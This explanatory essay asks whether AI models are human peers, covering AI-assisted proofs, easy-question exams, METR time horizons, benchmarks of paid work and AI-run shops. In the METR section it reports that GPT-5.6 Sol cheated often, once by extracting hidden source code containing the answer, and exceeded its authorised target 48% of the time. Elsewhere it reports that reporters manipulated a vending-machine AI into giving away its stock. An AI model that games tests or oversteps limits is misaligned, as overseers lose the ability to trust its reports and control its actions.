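Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far off the estimate can be. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The formula is off by 38,263, and the hypothesis implies an error of no more than about 1.1 million. It sets a similar limit for every larger number.

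Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so that a program can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), after confirming that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checking programs accepted it. The proof is correct, but mathematicians may need years to work out its main ideas.

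Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with a simpler kind of mathematics, then moved the search to another kind, where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end of the argument.

Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December, and people contributed less to it. The problem is about linear operators, a kind of rule for moving the points of a space. For example, one such rule takes the point (*x*, *y*) to (2*x* + *y*, *x* + 2*y*). It moves (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (2, 2) to (6, 6), so points on the line through them stay on that line. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. If the coordinates can be complex numbers, every linear rule on a space with finitely many dimensions has at least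 one such line.

The hard case has infinitely many dimensions. Each point is an endless list of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. One rule shifts every number one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. It doesn't keep any line in place, but it turns every list that starts with 0 into another list that starts with 0, so the lists that start with 0 form an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians wanted to know whether every such rule (strictly, every bounded linear operator) has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

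Claude's five-page paper constructs a rule for moving points in a space. If you start from any point except zero and keep applying the rule, you can combine the resulting points to get as close as you like to any point in the space.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how the proof came about. An internal research model found it on 14 November. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, it had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a related but more modest question. Both constructions use finite blocks, but Claude joined copies of a block with small disturbances, whereas OpenAI kept the blocks apart. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and improved the writing with Claude.

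Experts had got this problem wrong before. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every such rule has an invariant subspace, but withdrew it after someone found a gap. Per Enflo made the same claim in 2023. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version of Claude's proof, and three checking programs accepted it. Its report, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), also confirms that the formal statement is about the right kind of space.

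### An exam of easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe Google's test. They started with widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes by AI models and wrote new questions that required the same abilities. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models available in spring 2026 also had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four tries.

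One question about a picture, for example, is "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is four. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers wrote variants of every question, such as one that asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase, and kept only variants that some model had failed. Four people then tried each original question, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three got right, along with any they found ambiguous or faulty. This left 136 groups of four questions, or 544 in all.

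Each model received two scores. The first is the usual percentage of right answers on a single try. The second is the chance that all 16 answers are right when the model tries each of the four questions in a group four times.

| Who answered | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
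| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| One person, original questions only | 90.8% | Not tested |

The five models average 86% on the stricter measure. Small error rates add up over 16 answers. A model that made a random mistake 2% of the time would get all 16 right only 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra did better than this because it nearly always got a particular question right on every try or wrong on every try, rather than making mistakes at random.

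The bottom row is more surprising, because a person answering once did worse than all five models. People understood the questions but made slips. In the larger set from which the researchers chose the final questions, three out of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

Nobody knows how people would do on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers to be right. If their mistakes were random, they would manage this about 21% of the time, far less often than the best models. If most of the mistakes were on a few awkward questions, people would do much better.

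### What the scores can and can't show

The questions are not a fair sample of easy questions, so the best models' scores of 96% to 98% don't show how often those models get easy questions right. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 easy questions wrong, a score of 99%. If test writers keep only 500 of the 10,000, all of which fooled some earlier model, they might include 20 of the 100 questions this model gets wrong. The model would then score 96% on the test.

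The selection also favoured people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people got right, which guaranteed a human score of at least 75%. Before this step, people scored 80% on the 315 questions. The exam is therefore good evidence that odd failures still happen, and it is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how common these failures are in everyday use.

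Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers given by the 18 models in the main comparison. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. The 73% depends partly on the mix of questions, since 58% of them had pictures. But models were also less reliable on questions with pictures. The nine best models got all 16 answers right for 83% to 97% of the text groups, compared with 64% to 89% of the groups with pictures.

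Some other visual tests show a much larger gap. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96% on tasks such as counting the separate regions of a drawing, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 11%. The same model scored 84.5% on a single try at Google's exam, so a model's performance on visual tests depends heavily on what it has to look for.

Models newer than GPT-5.5 still have trouble with counting and with reading text in pictures. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models tried each question three times, and 62% of the counting questions went unsolved. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but the best score by any model for recognising text was 45%.

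### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, but very little time to work on abstract reasoning. We find seeing easy because the brain does the difficult part without our noticing.

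Machines seem to fail at what people find easy partly because of which tasks people talk about. People rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as telling day from night, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's exchange rates. With those left out, the remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other.

Google's exam has the same problem. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). But the researchers looked for questions that seemed easy for people and had fooled a model, so some reversal would appear even if people and models mostly found the same things difficult.

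How long ago an ability evolved is also a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Face recognition evolved long before language, but computers were very good at it years before they could hold a conversation.

Robots still provide good evidence for Moravec's view. Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a robot walks into a stranger's house and makes a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, recognise the coffee machine, look for a mug and coffee, and work out the controls. Most adults could do this, perhaps after some searching.

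In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots running a model called π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in. They put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. This was progress, because earlier robots had mostly worked in places where they had practised. But the robots still made mistakes, and they had practised the same kinds of chores in other homes. Wozniak's test is harder because the robot also has to work out how to use an unfamiliar machine.

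That demonstration is more than a year old, and robots have probably improved since. Anyone who claims that a robot can now pass Wozniak's test should report how many unfamiliar kitchens it tried, how often it produced a cup of coffee, and how often a person took over by remote control. A video of one success is not enough, because even an unreliable robot can be filmed succeeding after a few tries. If making coffee takes 12 steps and a robot gets each right 95% of the time, it will succeed in only about 54% of attempts.

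### Why some abilities lag behind

This unevenness may arise because developers can train models most effectively where a program can check the answers. The program Lean can check a proof in any branch of mathematics, so a model can attempt thousands of proofs and be rewarded for each one that works, without anyone reading them. No program can judge as reliably whether a joke is funny or a bed is neatly made. This explanation fits the scores on Google's exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right for 98% of the groups involving mathematics or manipulating symbols.

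But the number of mugs in a picture is easy to check too. A developer could generate a million pictures with known numbers of mugs and reward a model for counting correctly. Checkable answers make a skill easier to improve, but somebody also has to decide that the skill is worth training.

Some evidence suggests that developers' priorities affect which tasks models fail at. In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), the best of 39 models, GPT-5.5, scores 56% overall. But models do well on Bongard problems, which involve finding what distinguishes one set of pictures from another. The paper suggests that this is because researchers have worked on these puzzles for so long. Weaknesses can also shrink quickly. In less than three months, OpenAI's best result on the visual part of Google's exam rose from 74% with GPT-6 Astra to 90% with GPT-6.2 Astra, on the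 measure that requires 16 right answers.

Another explanation is a shortage of data about physical tasks. Language models train on trillions of words, but there is no comparable record of people handling objects. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, along with data from other robots and the web. A toddler who is awake for 12 hours a day is awake for 400 hours in about five weeks. Text doesn't make up for the shortage very well because people rarely write down what everyone knows, such as how tightly to hold a full mug.

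Plentiful text can also cause mistakes. In 8% of the wrong answers on Google's exam, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question differed in an important detail.

A shortage of data explains clumsy robots well, but it explains miscounted mugs less convincingly. The internet has billions of pictures, but precise descriptions of them may be scarce. A typical caption might mention mugs on a table, but not that there are seven or that three are steaming.

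Captions could matter because of how models take in images. In a common design, software cuts the picture into small squares, and a neural network turns each square into a list of numbers for the language model to process alongside words. Many of these networks learned by matching pictures to captions, so their training did little to preserve details that captions leave out. In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues found pairs of visibly different pictures that one such network encoded almost identically. Language models that accept images often failed to answer simple questions about the differences.

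Google's exam is indirect evidence that something similar still happens. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Longer reasoning can't recover a detail that the model never received, though it can correct a mistake in a calculation.

The model might also receive the details but not use them properly. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* argues that models often succeed by recognising the concepts in a picture, without really processing what it looks like. Such a model could recognise a bunch of keys but not tell where one key ends and the next begins. Companies reveal too little about their best models for outsiders to know which explanation is right.

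### Aren't people jagged too?

A natural reply is that every mind looks uneven when measured against a different kind of mind. Judged by what calculators do well, people would be poor at multiplication but unexpectedly able to walk. People are also uneven by their own standards, as their mistakes on Google's exam show.

Calling a machine a person's peer compares it with people, so human abilities are the right standard, even though uneven abilities don't show a lack of intelligence. If the claim covers everything people can typically do, it has to include counting objects and making coffee.

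Models are also less consistent than people across similar questions. If someone can count the mugs in one picture, you can be fairly sure they could count those in a similar picture, but you can be less sure with a model. Kelly and colleagues checked that all four versions of one group of spatial questions required the same reasoning and had clear answers. Yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions had only 11 wrong answers combined.

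Uneven ability does more harm when nobody can predict the failures. An electrician who knows he is colour-blind can ask a colleague to identify the wires. Another electrician who misreads one wire in 200, with no pattern, may make fewer mistakes overall but is harder to work with safely, because no one knows when to check. A model that usually counts correctly but sometimes miscounts without warning is hard to rely on for the same reason.

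A weakness hardly matters for some purposes. A mathematician who wants help with a proof has no reason to care whether Claude can count mugs, especially since Lean will check the proof. Claude can be a mathematician's peer at proving theorems without being one at warehouse work, where counting things is a large part of the job.

An occasional silly mistake shouldn't disqualify a machine as a peer. People make them too, and the best models may now make fewer on easy text questions. A stronger reason not to call them peers is that they often fail at tasks most people can do, such as the harder visual tests and manual work.

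### Solving problems and finding ideas

Both of the mathematical successes were solutions to problems that were already famous. Solving a problem someone else posed might not require the same ability as having a new idea, so the proofs don't show that machines can do everything a great scientist does.

Sceptics sometimes say that models only recombine what they have read. In August, for example, Anthropic reported a partial result by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude raised this minimum to 67.2% by combining results from recent papers with one from 2000.

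But mathematicians combine earlier results too, and nobody had seen that these could be combined this way. Torres reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the full proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If using earlier work made a proof unoriginal, few human proofs would count as original. A better question is whether a machine can find a problem worth solving, or see that the usual way of thinking about a subject is wrong.

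Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test of this. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The system could not have read the answer, and its theory would be easy to check. It should explain, for instance, why Mercury's orbit turns 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

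Much of what the system would need would be in its training data. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, which implies that nothing can travel faster than light, whereas in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly. He had realised that a person falling freely feels no weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. But nobody had combined these ideas. When Einstein calculated in 1911 how much the Sun bends starlight, he got about half the right figure, because he was not yet treating space as curved.

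The result would depend heavily on what the researchers asked. Asking the system for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time would give away the main idea. Even asking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity would tell it which problem to work on. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at very similar equations in late 1915, months after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem, which suggests that a brilliant solver could do the last part quickly once somebody else had set up the question. To test for new ideas, researchers would have to ask something much vaguer, such as what is wrong with current physics, and see what the system pursued.

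Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system trained only on that text might fail because it had too little to learn from. Developers would also have to keep out later material, such as a modern introduction to an old book, because a success would mean little if even a few pages about Einstein's theory got through.

Hassabis's proposal is also a very demanding test of whether a machine is a person's peer, because passing it would take exceptional originality. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity, and Einstein himself relied on his friend Marcel Grossmann for much of the mathematics. A system that failed the test might therefore still be the equal of most working scientists. Researchers could learn more about ordinary originality by using many cut-off dates and smaller discoveries, including ones that several people made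 independently at about the same time. They could then compare how often the machine finds the next step with how often the scientists of the day did.

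## Can machines do a person's job unsupervised?

When Claude proves a famous theorem, people have already posed the problem and a program can check the answer. Few paid jobs come with both a ready-made problem and an automatic check. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which measures AI progress by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. He thought a single system should be able to learn any of these jobs, as a new employee does, instead of engineers building a separate program for each. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this test as even more demanding than Goertzel's, in which a robot has to earn a university degree.

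Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, convention planner and housekeeping cleaner. Robots are still too unreliable for the cleaner's job, so most of the argument is about work done at a computer. OpenAI's definition of AGI closely resembles Nilsson's test and also refers to paid work.

### Why a job is more than its tasks

A convention planner books rooms, compares quotes and writes invitations, and current AI systems can do each of these well. But a client may ask only for "something memorable" for 300 people next March. The planner has to find out what that means, and the client may not know until they have turned down two proposals. Over the months of planning, a speaker cancels and the hotel is sold. Much of the work is dealing with people who want different things. And if the planner orders 30 vegetarian meals instead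 of 300, nobody else may notice the mistake until the meals are served.

If an AI can do every task in a job but needs a person to assign each one, that person still has work to do. To do the job unsupervised, the AI would have to work out what needs doing, keep at it for months and catch its own mistakes.

Astra seems better than its predecessor at handling unclear requests. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an OpenAI demonstration in which both models had to build a website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Astra asks the right question, but asking it here could have avoided 13 minutes of wasted work.

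### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes, which is usually several times longer than the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

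An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve gives an 80% chance.

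OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as LessWrong user tdko noted at the time. These figures imply a *b* of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 about a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Taken literally, the same curve implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But many employers would want a success rate closer to 99% than to 50% before they stopped checking the work.

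A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knew in advance which tasks it would always complete could safely hand those over.

The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently about every four months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes how hard it has been to keep up. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

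In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra, and got three very different results depending on how it handled attempts in which Sol cheated. Sol cheated often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
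| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The cheating also matters for employment, because a manager who isn't watching can't tell a finished job from a faked one. OpenAI reports an improvement on a related test of whether a model exceeds what it is allowed to do when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

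Huxiu gives Astra a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. METR does not seem to have published either figure for Astra. The 12-hour figure matches METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so both numbers may be for that older model.

### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models, which makes its time horizon estimates fragile. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) measured how long people took on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours on this task set unreliable. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

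The same multiple of time can also mean a larger or smaller step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart can hide periods of fast and slow progress.

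METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work. The people it timed knew nothing about the project, so eight hours is how long the work would take a new contractor. Someone who had worked on the code for years might need far less. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check most of the results. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

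Longer horizons alone won't fix this. In a January note, METR (2026) asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all. METR couldn't tell from its data, because none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a person.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's attempt to deal with some of these problems. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Progress on checkable tasks continued at its exponential pace. But models also had to design new tests of AI, which is what METR's own staff do for a living,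 and the METR researchers who scored these tests found none of them useful.

Records of real work also give much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. For the best models in September, the projected 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the horizon from OpenAI's real work and 177 times the one from Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

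Part of the gap comes from the projection, which METR did not measure and which lies beyond the range METR trusts. Comparing the same models on both sides cuts the ratios to 33 and 41. Naam also responds to critics who suggest that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a factor of 33 is hard to explain away entirely, and it is consistent with METR's own findings on messy work.

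### Small errors and long jobs

Long jobs are hard partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. An improvement that would hardly show up on a test of single steps therefore turns a worker who usually fails into one who usually succeeds.

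People make errors more often than once in 1,000 steps and still finish long jobs, because they notice most of their mistakes. If the 99% worker catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the success rate rises to 90%, the same as for a worker who makes a tenth as many mistakes but repairs none.

Regular checks help in a similar way. If the worker does the 100 steps in ten blocks of ten, each block comes out right about 90% of the time. If a reliable check after each block sends faulty ones back for a second try, the chance that a block fails twice is less than 1%, and the whole job succeeds about 91% of the time. The retries add about a tenth to the work. Software suits AI agents well because a program's tests can check each block in seconds.

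The calculation assumes that the second try is independent of the first. An agent that misread the instructions will probably misread them again, and GPT-5's consistent failure on a third of mid-length tasks shows that models do have such blind spots. Some mistakes also can't be undone. A coding agent can restore yesterday's version of a file, but a planner can't unsend an email that gave 300 guests the wrong date.

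GPT-5's two horizons suggest that accumulated slips explain only some of its failures. If GPT-5 had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than it would have with a constant risk. Some of those tasks were probably too hard for it, even though they were short.

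### Tests closer to paid work

Several benchmarks use work that people have been paid to do, or tasks modelled on it. One is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

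The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month later. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including architecture, video animation and game design. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks done on a computer. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, covers office workflows across several business applications. A program checks whether the right information ended up in the right places. Astra's scores on both benchmarks come from OpenAI via the AGI Society.

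| Test | What the AI has to do | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Match or beat a professional on one piece of work | 48% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025); 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project to a client's satisfaction | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete a long professional task | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
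| AutomationBench | Leave the right data in every application | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Only the first two compare the AI directly with a person's work on the same assignment. OpenAI didn't report a GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. The Remote Labor Index score is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what Astra could do. But it can be usefully compared with the first GDPval score, which appeared within about a month of it. AI seemed nearly level with professionals on GDPval but able to do almost none of their work on the Remote Labor Index.

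The instructions account for some of the difference. Each GDPval task comes with the necessary files and a full brief, so someone has already worked out what needs doing. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to less than half their length, because it had to work out for itself what mattered. The freelance projects also involve files, such as 3D models and edited video, that agents at the time could barely inspect, so an agent might not notice that a character in its own animation was missing an arm.

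Scores also depend on how the work is marked. If a report has ten parts and an AI gets each right 80% of the time, graders may still prefer its report to a professional's if it is better written and its errors are small. But if a client needs all ten parts to be right, the AI's report will pass only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). AutomationBench is closer to the client's standard. If its workflows had 20 steps each, a system that made a mistake in only one step out of 23 would score 41%.

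People who use Astra for software tend to be more impressed than these scores would suggest. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by a group with early access, calls it a fully capable AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. The group found Astra could choose and train models, deploy whole systems and manage other agents. But the group chose what it worked on and could see whether the systems ran.

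An AI agent that often fails can still save money if checking its work is cheap. Suppose a task costs $50 when a person does it, and an agent costs $6 and succeeds 41% of the time. If checking the result costs $8 and a person redoes the failures, the average cost is $43.50 (6 + 8 + 0.59 × 50), so using the agent saves money. If checking costs $25, the average rises to $60.50, which is more than having a person do the task from the start. Businesses can therefore gain a lot from systems that could not hold any job by themselves, so rising use of AI at work is poor evidence that it passes Nilsson's test.

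### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, study how AI systems behave when they run things by themselves. They told Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that they wanted to see how models act in situations they expect to become common. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

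Andon Labs wrote on its blog that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space, as blooloop's *Andon Market* reports. Luna designed the shop, posted job adverts and interviewed candidates by phone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) adds that Luna sets prices, chooses stock and deals with suppliers, while human employees greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna does a large part of a shop manager's job, and it began without a list of tasks.

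Running the shop day to day went less well. Within two weeks Luna had made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September the shop had lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu. At that rate, the original $100,000 would last about six and a half months. Huxiu blames poor judgement, and mentions that rent went unpaid and that Luna granted leave too freely. Schäfer also reports losses in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, but found that the employees were happy.

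Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna's first dismissal involved an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but lost track of it, and applied it only after a reminder. It issued several warnings and then recommended dismissal. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, says that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, and that the case illustrates how agents struggle to act unless something prompts them. A human manager would probably have noticed the problem by the fifth or sixth late arrival without a reminder.

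The loss is weak evidence about Luna's ability. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and this one had an expensive location and no established customers. To judge Luna, Andon Labs would need a similar shop run by a person on the same budget. The mistakes are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on the local market. Forgetting one's own rules, ordering goods nobody needs and failing to pay the rent would get a human manager into trouble in any shop.

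A second trial by Andon Labs points to the same weakness. In April, the company gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, about $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and hired staff. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the cause was limited context, because Mona had no record of old orders once they dropped out of the text the model could read.

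Better notes might have prevented some of those orders, but the café's other problems continued. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that most days in November still brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Both trials began months before Astra's release, so they don't show how it would do, but they suggest that an agent can handle most of a manager's separate tasks and still manage badly.

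An unsupervised worker also has to deal with people who want to take advantage of it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an earlier vending machine for which Andon Labs supplied the hardware and software. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the AI that ran it into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt. A benchmark with fixed tasks would miss this weakness, because nobody in it tries to cheat the AI.

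### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a public bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage bet $20,000 that it will, against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity.

Two of the tasks are to understand a new film and a new novel as an ordinary person would, including the characters' motives. Two others are to write short biographies and legal briefs without making anything up. An AI must also master the basics of almost any new video game within hours, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't a programmer, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write Pulitzer-standard books, write Oscar-standard screenplays and make Nobel-standard discoveries, all with little or no human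 help.

No official count exists, but a generous one would be three, well short of eight. AI has clearly come closest on mathematical proofs. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes solution, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in Lean. Results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games suggest the video game task is close too, though commercial games are much larger. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem could plausibly count as a great discovery, but judges would have to decide whether it changed how mathematicians think or only settled an old question.

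Machines may be closer to doing several of the other tasks than they seem, because the remaining gap is proof of reliability. Anyone can get a good legal brief from a current model, but showing that the model doesn't invent cases requires checking a large number of briefs. Even if 300 in a row contained no invented cases, the true share of briefs with one could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). The books and screenplays are further off, though few people could write them either.

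Marcus referred to the list when he responded to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. The list is a reasonable test of that claim because he and Brundage settled on it almost two years earlier, so neither can adjust it to suit the latest model.

### When might machines do everyone's job?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before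 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The shorter forecast relies mainly on evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, the gains compound. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that simply extrapolating this trend would give superintelligence within a year.

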